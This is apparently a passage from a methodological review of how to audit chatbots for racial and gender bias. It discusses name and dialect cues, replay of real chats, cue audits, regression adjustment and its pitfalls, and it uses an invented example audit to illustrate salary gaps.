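Templates prevent accidental differences in wording, but they don't control for what a label or name suggests besides race. They also work only for cues that fit into a slot, which rules out dialect.

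### Neutral inserts and paraphrases

Any note about the user lengthens the prompt. To measure the effect of the added length, a researcher can add an equally long note with no demographic content, such as the user's time zone. Comparing two demographic notes of equal length doesn't require this control, because both add the same length. But the neutral note can show which group's answers changed. If answers with a "White" note match those with the neutral note and answers with a "Black" note are lower, the gap comes from the label "Black".

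Models change some answers after almost any rewording, so researchers can use paraphrases to test whether changing the user's identity has a larger effect. *Compared to What?* (2026) re-examined a medical triage study that had reported effects of gender and language style. It compared the answers to each altered prompt with the answers to a paraphrase that changed the same share of the text. Of 120 tests, only 5 were significant after correction, all for colourful language on a model with 8 billion parameters.

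In *Compared to What?*, the effect of altering the prompt exceeded the variation between repeated runs in 14 of 24 combinations of alteration, task and model. In 12 of those 14, it did not exceed the effect of a paraphrase, so a comparison with repeated runs alone would have made the alterations seem to matter more often.

These tests measured how much answers changed, but changes in opposite directions can cancel out in a group gap. An auditor should therefore also compare average shifts.

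Paraphrasing the request can reveal whether a gap depends on one phrasing. Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) give an example from ChatGPT in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*. When asked to "suggest 5 simple projects for ece", ChatGPT suggested projects in early childhood education about half the time for a user named Ashley and 5 percent of the time for one named Anthony. Otherwise it suggested projects in electrical and computer engineering. The difference disappeared when "some" replaced "5" in the request.

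### Random names and crossed cues

Using several names per group keeps one unusual name from determining the result. Suppose each name shifts a model's average salary recommendation by its own amount, with a standard deviation of $300. With $k$ names per group, these shifts alone give the gap a standard error of

$$300 \times \sqrt{\frac{2}{k}}$$

That is $300 with two names per group, about $95 with 20 and $60 with 50. Adding more requests doesn't reduce it.

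Gaebler and colleagues drew each applicant's name at random from a list of 20 full names for each group. To build the lists, they trained a classifier on 100,000 names from North Carolina's voter file and kept the names it rated most typical of each group. Random drawing can't remove other signals that the names on a list share, such as social class.

A *crossed design* can separate two attributes that usually occur together. To separate race from class, the researcher needs four lists of names, with a lower-status and a higher-status list for each race. If $y$ is the average answer for each list, the race effect is

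$$\frac{(y_{\text{Black, low}} - y_{\text{White, low}}) + (y_{\text{Black, high}} - y_{\text{White, high}})}{2}$$

Matching name lists on social class makes class affect both sides of each comparison equally, but only if the model associates the matched lists with the same class. Models differ in how they rate the status of names, so the researcher should check the match with the model under test.

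It is harder to separate the effect of dialect from the effect of the race a model infers from it. Researchers can test this by writing each request in both AAVE and SAE and stating in both versions that the user is White. If the model still suggests a lower salary for the AAVE version, an inference that the user is Black is unlikely to explain the difference, provided the model treats the user as White. Haq and Saldías used dialect and stated identity in separate prompts, so their data do not allow this comparison.

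Combining every attribute with every other can produce implausible people. Tamkin and colleagues' dataset includes a 20-year-old retired schoolteacher who has been an insurance customer for many years, and a candidate with 100 years of experience. Christian and Mazor removed age because they could not distinguish unfair treatment of such people from reasonable or legally required treatment.

### Conversations matched on topic

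Researchers can't cross earlier conversations with topic in the same way, because real users choose what to say next. The closest option is to match conversations that began alike, as Tonneau and colleagues did with the preset openers in Community Alignment. Then one group's conversations don't start with job hunting while the other's start with luxury travel.

The match covers only the first message, so later messages can still differ. In one conversation, the user first says they want to learn a musical instrument, then asks what would suit "a middle-aged adult who has never really learned to play". Another user with the same first message might then ask about a child's piano lessons. Matching on the whole conversation would remove more of these differences, but also more of what real users reveal about themselves.

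PRISM users did not start from the same opening message. For example, one claimed that African Americans should receive reparations, and another asked whether Coke or Pepsi was better. Matching conversations on topic is appropriate only if the researcher treats topic as a confounder.

### Changing a name in real text

Researchers can also start with text that people wrote for their own purposes and change only the identity. Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI did this with 1.1 million requests that ChatGPT subscribers had sent in late 2023 and early 2024. They replayed the first message of each chat with a different stored name. They could not replay whole chats, because a different first reply might have led the user to write a different second message.

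The study used 350 names and six models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1-preview, and divided the requests into 66 tasks, such as writing a story or debugging code. For each request, it generated replies for two randomly chosen names per group. GPT-4o then compared pairs of replies, without being shown which name had received which, and judged whether giving one reply to a woman and the other to a man would reflect a harmful stereotype.

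Random variation alone can produce stereotyped pairs of responses. If the model suggests engineering and education projects equally often to everyone, the woman will get education and the man engineering in a quarter of pairs, and the reverse will happen in another quarter. Eloundou and colleagues therefore subtracted the reverse rate from the stereotyped rate, which gives zero in this case.

The net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1 percent for every model on a random sample of English chats. The rate was higher for open-ended writing. It exceeded 2 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo when users asked for a story, but stayed below 1 percent for the other models on every task. In the 2025 conference version, the quality of GPT-4o mini's replies, as judged by GPT-4o, did not differ significantly by gender or race across 100,000 chats.

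The results for race are less certain, because GPT-4o's judgements agreed less well with people's. The correlation was 0.86 for gender, 0.67 for comparisons of Black and White names and 0.34 for comparisons of Hispanic and White names.

Stereotype rates also depended on where the name appeared. For GPT-4o mini, they were about twice as high when the name came from ChatGPT's memory feature as when it came from the user's custom instructions. The system message for custom instructions states that the profile is irrelevant to 99 percent of requests, which may explain the difference. Two replay studies that use the same names and requests could therefore report different gaps if they put the names in different places.

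Replay keeps the wording of each request fixed, so it can't detect differences caused by how groups write or what they ask about. A request may also contain hints about its original author that conflict with the new name. Eloundou and colleagues filtered out the few requests that openly implied a gender or race, but subtler hints would remain.

Gaebler and colleagues faced the same problem with job applications and edited them more heavily. A historically Black college or a women's college could contradict the race or gender implied by a new name, so they randomly assigned each applicant one of three large Texas universities. They also used fixed placeholders to replace mentions of a husband or wife, of being a mother or father, and of ethnic background.

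Across eight models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, the female versions scored moderately higher than the male ones. Asian, Black and Hispanic versions generally scored moderately higher than White ones, though Mistral's models showed smaller differences. For GPT-3.5, the pattern persisted when the researchers reworded the instructions, left out the interviews, or moved the job from a diverse Texas district to a mostly White one in West Virginia.

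Models could still infer race and gender from applications without names and pronouns. Because this leftover information is the same in every version of an application, it can't create a gap by itself, but it may weaken the signal from the new name.

### The cue audit

Every design leaves something uncontrolled, so Tonneau and colleagues recommend a *cue audit* before a researcher draws conclusions about groups. The researcher measures how strongly each cue leads the model to infer the group, how it changes the prompt's wording, structure and emotional tone, and what other social attributes it probably conveys. Tonneau and colleagues also recommend using several realistic cues and reporting each result separately, along with the range.

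A small hypothetical audit shows how this works. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot recommends lower starting salaries to Black men than to White men because it infers their race. The auditor takes 400 requests that state the job, city, education and experience, and prepares 11 versions of each:

- the plain SAE request, a paraphrase of it, and the request with a neutral note about the user's time zone
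- the request with a note that the user is a Black man, and with a note that he is a White man
- the request with a Black man's name, and with a White man's name, each drawn from 20 names and with the same average number of syllables in both lists
- the request in AAVE, and in informal SAE with slang and casual spelling
- the AAVE and informal SAE requests again, both with a note that the user is a White man

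A program confirms that each pair of notes differs only in the race word or the name, and native speakers check the AAVE and informal versions. Before looking at any salaries, the auditor asks the model to guess the race and social class of each writer. The auditor then collects five answers to each version, 22,000 in all. The table gives the invented results, and every column shows the first group's value minus the second's.

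| Comparison | Signal contrast (points) | Working-class guesses (points) | Reading grade | Salary gap (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated identity, Black and White | 99 | 5 | 0.0 | −$620 (−$790 to −$450) |
| Names, Black and White | 12 | 25 | 0.0 | −$190 (−$390 to $10) |
| AAVE and plain SAE | 14 | 45 | −0.6 | −$4,100 (−$4,400 to −$3,800) |
| AAVE and informal SAE | 13 | 15 | −0.1 | −$1,500 (−$1,800 to −$1,200) |
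| AAVE and informal SAE, both users noted as White | 0 | 15 | −0.1 | −$1,400 (−$1,700 to −$1,100) |

The controls help to explain the first row. Suppose the neutral note lowers the average recommendation by $160, the "White man" note by $180 and the "Black man" note by $800. The White label then has little effect beyond that of adding a note, and nearly all of the gap comes from the Black label. Suppose also that a paraphrase changes a typical answer by about $1,350, up or down, but changes the average by only $40. A $620 difference on a single request would then be indistinguishable from prompt noise, but an average difference of $620 across 400 requests would be well beyond the ordinary noise.

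The name result is inconclusive. The interval includes zero but also gaps of up to $390, and the signal is weak. Even a clear gap might have come from class, since the model guessed a working-class background 25 points more often for the Black names.

When both versions are informal, the dialect gap shrinks from $4,100 to $1,500, so casual style accounts for $2,600 of it. Telling the model that both users are White barely reduces the gap further. The remaining gap therefore probably comes from AAVE grammar or the social class it suggests, not from the model inferring that the user is Black.

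The auditor can report that this chatbot recommends less to men described as Black. It also recommends less for requests in AAVE, mostly for reasons other than a guess about the writer's race. The auditor should not average the rows into a single racial gap, because the result would depend mainly on how many versions of each cue the audit happened to include.

### Control against realism

The clearest answer in that audit comes from stating the user's race, which is also its least natural cue because few people begin a salary question that way. Tonneau and colleagues argue that this trade-off is general. A stated identity changes little besides the group, whereas names, conversations and dialect resemble ordinary use more closely but introduce other differences. Weeber and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions from one cue, especially an overly explicit one that users rarely provide.

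The requests can be unrealistic too. Eloundou and colleagues mixed 18,900 decision prompts from the dataset by Tamkin and colleagues with an equal number of real chat messages, and had a program sort them into two clusters by similarity of meaning. The clusters matched the two sources with at least 99.7 percent accuracy. People use ChatGPT to write their own résumés more than to screen other people's, so bias in one kind of task may not carry over to the other. But the decision prompts came from only 70 scenarios, which makes them easy to separate from almost anything else, and the clustering doesn't show that the models' biases differ between the two kinds of text.

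Whether control or realism matters more depends on the claim. An auditor who wants to show that a model responds to race itself needs prompts that differ only in race, even if nobody would write them. Showing that a chatbot serves its users equally requires the cues those users actually give, in the same proportions.

Replaying real requests with a new stored name comes close to meeting both needs, but only for users whose names the chatbot knows. When Eloundou and colleagues wrote their paper, ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15 percent of chats. In the rest, a user's race or gender could usually affect the reply only through what the user wrote. Replay keeps that text the same, so it can't measure this effect.

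## What can statistical adjustment recover, and when does it mislead?

An auditor who can't rerun an experiment with better prompts may try to correct its results. If one group's prompts are harder to read, the auditor can use a regression to estimate the effect of reading grade and subtract that effect from the gap. If a demographic cue is weak, the auditor can scale up the measured gap. Both corrections require assumptions that most audits don't meet.

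### One regression for every cue

Tonneau and colleagues pooled all their cues in one regression for each model and task. For version $j$ of request $b$, it is

$$y_{bj} = \alpha_b + \beta B_{bj} + \theta U_{bj} + \delta C_{bj} + \eta N_{bj} + \gamma F_{bj} + e_{bj}$$

The answer is $y_{bj}$. $B$ is 1 if the model guessed that the user was Black and $U$ is 1 if it answered "Unknown", so $\beta$ compares a guess of Black with a guess of White. $C$ is 1 if the researchers cued the user as Black and $N$ is 1 if they cued no race. $F$ is the reading grade and $e$ is everything else. Because the regression holds the guess constant, $\delta$ captures anything a Black cue conveys that is not reflected in the guess, such as social class or a slight leaning towards Black.

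The term $\alpha_b$ is the *prompt fixed effect*, a separate average for each request. Every request has 1,025 versions, including 600 with names and 400 with earlier conversations. The regression compares these versions only with one another, so differences between requests, such as a serious symptom or a well-paid job, can't be mistaken for an effect of race.

The table's estimates are in percentage points for healthcare and legal advice and in dollars for salaries. The last two columns come from the regression above. The "five more features" are length, vocabulary variety, syntactic depth, sentiment and politeness.

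| Model and task | Guess of Black, no controls | Guess of Black, cued race and grade controlled | Guess of Black, five more features controlled | Black cue | One extra grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, healthcare | +8.2 | +5.0 | +4.1 | +0.4 | −1.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, legal | +8.6 | +4.2 | +0.4 | −1.5 | −2.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, salary | +$399 | +$427 | +$766 | +$164 | +$110 |
| GPT-5.2, healthcare | +1.2 | 0.0 | +1.1 | +1.3 | +0.5 |
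| GPT-5.2, legal | −1.1 | −0.4 | −1.6 | −1.0 | −0.2 |
| GPT-5.2, salary | +$1,536 | +$1,239 | +$1,475 | +$238 | −$254 |
| OLMo2 7B, healthcare | −1.9 | −0.8 | −0.5 | 0.0 | +0.4 |
| OLMo2 7B, legal | −1.5 | +4.8 | +8.4 | +0.2 | +3.7 |
| OLMo2 7B, salary | +$7 | +$339 | +$1,310 | +$150 | +$400 |

Taken at face value, all three models recommend higher salaries to users they take to be Black.

The first version of the paper, which reported this regression only for Llama, concluded that the model's guess consistently had a larger effect than the cued race. With the other two models included, this is true in seven of the nine rows, including all of Llama's. The exceptions are GPT-5.2's healthcare and legal advice, where the cued race has the larger coefficient and the guess has no detectable effect.

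The first version also described readability's effect as robust and its contribution to explanatory power as substantial. In Llama's healthcare advice, adding reading grade raised the explained share of the variation between versions from 0.3 to 4.5 percent, and legal advice was similar. For salaries, the share reached only 0.1 percent. Neplenbroek and colleagues noted how little readability explains and looked for other causes. The direction of the effect also varies, since a higher reading grade goes with higher outcomes in five rows and lower outcomes in four.

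Tonneau and colleagues' revision includes a table that checks whether the effect of inferred race survives extra controls. Only three of its nine estimates were significant before the controls were added, and two of those three remained significant afterward. Tonneau and colleagues describe this as the effect surviving everywhere except in Llama's legal advice. Several estimates also changed a lot in size. Llama's legal coefficient fell by about 90%, and OLMo2's salary coefficient nearly quadrupled.

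The significance levels are also in doubt. GPT-5.2's salary coefficient of $1,239 is highly significant in one table, with a standard error of $78.50, but not significant in the table on extra controls. To lose significance, it would need a standard error at least eight times as large. The standard errors in the second table may allow for answers that share a request or cue, whereas those in the first seem to be calculated as if every answer were independent. The millions of answers are not independent, because they come from 600 name versions and 400 conversations. Llama's healthcare coefficient also fell from 5.9 points in the first version to 5.0 in the revision, a change of nearly 12 times the published standard error.

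### Putting the coefficients into the additive model

In the additive model, the gap equals the effect of the inferred group multiplied by the signal contrast. For Llama on healthcare, that effect is 4.98 points, so stated identity, with a contrast of 99.4 percent, should produce a gap of about 5 points. The gap should be 0.5 points for the Rosenman names, 0.2 for the Elder and Hayes names, and less than 0.1 for PRISM conversations.

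The regression coefficient is at least twice the actual difference between telling Llama that a user is Black and telling it that the user is White. Llama's healthcare ratios ranged from 0.983 to 1.025 across cues. Since at most 100 percent of White-cued prompts can get a yes, no cue can have favoured Black users by more than 2.5 percentage points.

The AAVE results show how much the estimated difference depends on the choice of regression. Llama guessed that the user was Black for 14.8 percent of the AAVE prompts, and translation lowered the reading grade by 0.65 on average. The table gives the predicted difference between AAVE and SAE healthcare requests, in percentage points.

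| Coefficients used | Inferred race | Reading grade | Cued race | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled regression, guess and grade only | +0.74 | +0.81 | Left out | +1.55 |
| Pooled regression, with cued race | +0.74 | +0.81 | −1.72 | −0.17 |
| Regression on AAVE prompts alone | +0.90 | +6.52 | Not estimated | +7.42 |

An auditor who used the first row would conclude that race and wording contribute about equally to the dialect effect. Including the cued-race term reverses the total. The term applies because an SAE request has no racial cue while an AAVE request counts as Black-cued, and uncued requests got more yes answers than the guess and grade predict. In the last row, wording accounts for nearly 90% of the effect, but the total is about three times the largest gap consistent with the published ratios. The regression behind that row compares different requests, so its grade coefficient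 is unreliable.

### When a coefficient stands for the type of cue

The pooled regression controls for differences between requests but not for differences between names, notes and conversations. Llama's recall and precision imply that it guessed Black for about 40 of the 1,025 versions of a typical request. About 27 of those contained a name, 11 stated the user's race and 2 followed a conversation. Conversations therefore make up about 5 percent of the prompts that Llama attributed to Black users and about 40 percent of the rest. If a long conversation makes Llama less likely to say yes, the coefficient on a guess of Black will be too high, regardless of how race affects Llama's answers. This bias probably explains why the result for stated identity falls so far short of the predicted 5 points.

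The coefficient for reading grade has the same problem, because it mostly reflects the difference between long conversations and short notes. Within the AAVE prompts, where every request has the same type of cue, the coefficient has the opposite sign in seven of the nine model-task combinations. The AAVE estimates are flawed in a different way, but the disagreement makes it hard to treat either set as the effect of readability.

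OLMo2's legal advice shows what can follow. With cued race controlled, a guess of Black went with 1.7 percentage points fewer yes answers. Adding reading grade turned this into 4.8 points more. When a regression omits grade, the coefficient on the guess absorbs the effect of grade times the difference in grade between prompts with different guesses. The two published estimates imply a difference of −1.77 grades:

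$$0.048 + 0.0368 \times (-1.77) \approx -0.017$$

OLMo2 guessed Black almost only when a note stated it, and about 7 of the 1,025 versions have such a note. The coefficient for Black therefore compares those few notes with hundreds of names and conversations. The result could be −1.7 or +4.8, depending on how well a straight line in reading grade describes the effect of adding a whole conversation, so neither figure is much evidence about race.

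A better regression would include an indicator for each type of cue, or estimate $\beta$ separately within each type. Separate estimates would also show whether a guess of Black has the same effect for every cue, as the pooled regression assumes. That assumption also makes the models hard to compare, because the mix of cues differs between them. Stated identities are about 2 percent of the prompts for the open models but about 29 percent of the cued prompts for which GPT-5.2 guessed a race, because Tonneau and colleagues sampled the other cues for GPT-5.2 to save money.

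### Controlling for something the cue has changed

A variable is *post-treatment* if the treatment can affect it. The model's guess is post-treatment because it depends on the cue. *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* (Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres, 2018) shows that controlling for such a variable can bias a result in either direction and by any amount, even when the treatment was assigned at random. Of 75 experimental studies published in three leading political science journals from 2012 to 2014, 35 either controlled for a post-treatment variable or dropped cases based on one.

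Suppose, for example, that a model ignores race but recommends $400 less for anyone it takes to be working class. An auditor tests it with 100 Black names and 100 White names, and half of each list sounds working class. The average recommendation is the same for both lists, so the measured group gap is correctly zero. But when asked the race of each name, the model guesses Black only for the working-class Black names and White for all the others. Gaddis found a milder version of this pattern in people.

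| Names | Model's guess | Average change in salary |
|---|---|---|
| White, both classes | White | −$200 |
| Black, middle class | White | $0 |
| Black, working class | Black | −$400 |

A regression on guessed and cued race uses the two Black rows to estimate the effect of being guessed Black, which comes out at −$400. It uses the two rows guessed White to estimate the effect of having a Black name, which comes out at +$200. Both true effects are zero. Dropping the names whose race the model guessed wrong also misleads, because it leaves only working-class Black names to compare with White names of both classes and produces a gap of −$200.

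Survey researchers can measure such variables before the treatment, but the questions may then change how people respond to it. *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs* (Blackwell, Brown and colleagues, 2025) analyses that trade-off. An auditor can avoid priming a model by asking for the guess in a new session, as Tonneau and colleagues did. Post-treatment bias remains, because the guess still depends on the name, and names that lead to different guesses also differ in other ways.

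Some variables are better to manipulate in the experiment than to adjust for statistically. *Identify Direct Effects in Survey Experiments Without Risky Assumptions* proposes randomly giving or withholding information about the suspected mediator along with the main treatment. In a name audit, half the requests could state that the user's parents were both lawyers. If the gap between Black and White names were $190 without that sentence and $70 with it, holding the user's background constant would reduce the gap by $120. The auditor would not need to assume that names with different class associations are otherwise alike.

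Even a sound adjustment can remove a difference that users experience. If the gap between two groups is $360 and job hunting accounts for $60 of it, a regression that controls for topic will give a gap of $300, but the average user in the lower group still gets $360 less. Neplenbroek and colleagues stress that differences arising through topic are still real differences in the advice people receive.

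### Scaling up a weak signal

Weak cues have also caused problems in experiments on people. In *Improving Compliance in Experimental Studies of Discrimination*, Kaufman, Grumbach and Celaya distinguish *noncompliance*, where people don't notice the cue or don't change their beliefs, from *nondiscrimination*, where people notice the cue and change their beliefs but treat the groups alike. They point out that researchers can't tell the two apart if they only vary the cue.

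The usual correction is to divide the gap by the signal contrast. If a cue makes a model infer the group in an extra 10 percent of prompts and produces a gap of $100, the effect of the inference would be $1,000. Economists call the cue an *instrument* for the inference. For this correction to work, according to Dafoe and colleagues, the researcher must assign cues at random, one prompt's cue must not affect another's answer, and the cue must never push an inference away from the intended group. The inference must also be measured without error, and the cue must affect the answer only through that inference.

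The additive model shows what happens when that last condition, the *exclusion restriction*, fails:

$$\frac{G}{S} = \beta + \frac{\sum_k \gamma_k D_k + R}{S}$$

Dividing the gap by $S$ recovers $\beta$ but also magnifies everything else in the gap. With Llama's coefficients and the Elder and Hayes names, inferred race contributes 0.16 points to the healthcare gap and the cued-race term adds 0.38, for a total of 0.54. Dividing by the contrast of 0.032 gives an effect of about 17 points, more than three times the 5-point effect used to calculate the gap. The correction is most accurate when the signal is strong and the gap needs little adjustment, as with stated identity, where it gives 5.4 points.

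The correction multiplies chance errors by the same factor, so a standard error of $100 becomes about $3,100. Forcing the model to guess can also make the correction too large. If those names make the model lean towards Black by 10 percentage points on average but change its stated guess in only 3.2 percent of cases, and the lean affects the advice, the correction will be about three times too large. For OLMo2 and AAVE, the correction is undefined because the contrast is zero and it would require dividing by zero.

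The choice of comparison also affects whether adjustment misleads. *Interpreting TSLS Estimators in Information Provision Experiments* (Vilfort and Zhang, 2025) studies this kind of correction in experiments that give people information. When the control group gets no information, two common versions of the method can give some individual effects a negative weight, so the estimate could be negative even if every individual effect were positive. Comparing a prompt that contains a cue with one that doesn't carries the same risk. Comparing a Black name with a White name is closer to the safer design, in which both groups get information.

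### What research on text as a treatment offers

Political scientists face a similar problem when they test the effect of, say, a negative campaign advertisement. They can assign whole texts at random, but as *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018) points out, they usually can't assign a feature of a text separately from the text that contains it. Fong and Grimmer, in *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments*, call such a feature a *latent treatment*. They define its effect as the difference it makes at each combination $b$ of the text's other relevant features, averaged over how common those combinations are:

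$$\sum_b \big(E[Y \mid Z=1, b] - E[Y \mid Z=0, b]\big)\Pr(b)$$

Here $Z$ is 1 if the text has the feature. Comparing averages gives this quantity only if the other features are unrelated to $Z$ or have no effect on the answer. In one of their invented examples, negative advertisements lower turnout by 8 percentage points. But discussing policy also affects turnout, and two thirds of the other advertisements do so, compared with a quarter of the negative ones. Comparing averages therefore gives a drop of 10.7 points, even though the researcher assigned the advertisements at random.

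Unlike most observational data, text contains every possible confounder, so a researcher who thinks of one can measure it even after the experiment. Fong and Grimmer advise adjusting for features that are common and likely to affect the response, but not for consequences of the treatment. For example, a hostile tone is part of what makes an advertisement negative, so a researcher studying negative advertisements shouldn't adjust for it. By the same reasoning, an auditor studying the effect of AAVE shouldn't adjust for the grammar that makes it AAVE.

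They also recommend writing many versions of each condition. In their review of two political science journals, 97 percent of the 29 survey experiments used a single text per condition, so each result might hold only for that text. Their own experiment, on support for protesters in Hong Kong, used many versions, which let them measure other features of the texts and adjust for them. Tonneau and colleagues' use of 50 names per group fits this advice. Their AAVE condition fits it less well because it has many requests but only one translation of each.

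None of these adjustments works where the groups' texts don't overlap in their features. Fong and Grimmer's definition requires texts with and without the feature for every combination of the other features. No name prompt in the pooled data resembles a 288-word conversation, and no SAE request contains habitual "be". A regression will still produce an estimate here by extending a straight line into a region with no data. If a feature can occur only with the treatment, the researcher may have to count it as part of the treatment.

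*Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Imai and Nakamura, 2026) adjusts for a language model's internal representation of the text instead of hand-picked scores such as reading grade. This could capture confounders that nobody thought to score, including formality, but it can't create overlap between the dialects. If the representation perfectly separates AAVE from SAE, no SAE text matches an AAVE text in everything but dialect.

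### Matching the adjustment to the quantity

An adjustment that suits one meaning of a group gap can spoil another.

| Quantity | Adjustments that suit it | Adjustments to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the inferred group | Compare versions of one request within one type of cue; control for wording that varies in both arms; divide by the signal contrast only if the cue has no other route to the answer | Dropping prompts the model guessed wrongly; pooling types of cue without indicators |
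| Effect of a particular cue | Prompt fixed effects, which reduce noise | Controlling for the model's guess, or for wording that belongs to the cue |
| Total difference between real users | Weighting the sample to match the users of interest | Controlling for topic, dialect or style |

The plain difference between the arms is usually the best estimate of a particular cue's effect, provided that both arms contain the same requests. The third row still leaves some choices about adjustment. Restricting PRISM to participants in the United States corrects for who took part, but controlling for what they talked about would change the quantity being estimated.

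### Controlling for confounders or describing the cue

Tonneau and colleagues first advised researchers to control explicitly for the confounders that cues carry, including social class, style and structure, so that the remaining difference would be meaningful. Their revised paper instead advises researchers to describe what each cue contains and report its result, without assuming that a single underlying effect of race remains once the confounders are removed.

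There are good reasons for the earlier advice. An auditor who reports that a model disadvantages Black users should be able to rule out that the difference arose only because those users' prompts were longer. Some questions also require an answer about race itself, which a list of components doesn't provide. For example, a developer may need to know whether to change how the model responds to identity or to casual spelling.

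But the first version also argued that a model doesn't appear to have a single response to demographics that holds across cues. If so, the effects would still differ between cues even with perfect control for wording. A model may respond to the word "Black", to a name and to habitual "be" for different reasons. The pooled regression can't test this, because it gives every cue the same $\beta$.

The choice depends partly on whether a feature can vary without the cue. Auditors can balance prompt length, list order and the number of syllables in a name, so they have little reason to leave them uncontrolled. They can partly separate class from race by choosing names carefully. They can't separate AAVE from its grammar, and the revision's advice is more defensible in that case, because a regression would have to estimate the effect of AAVE text without AAVE grammar, which doesn't exist.
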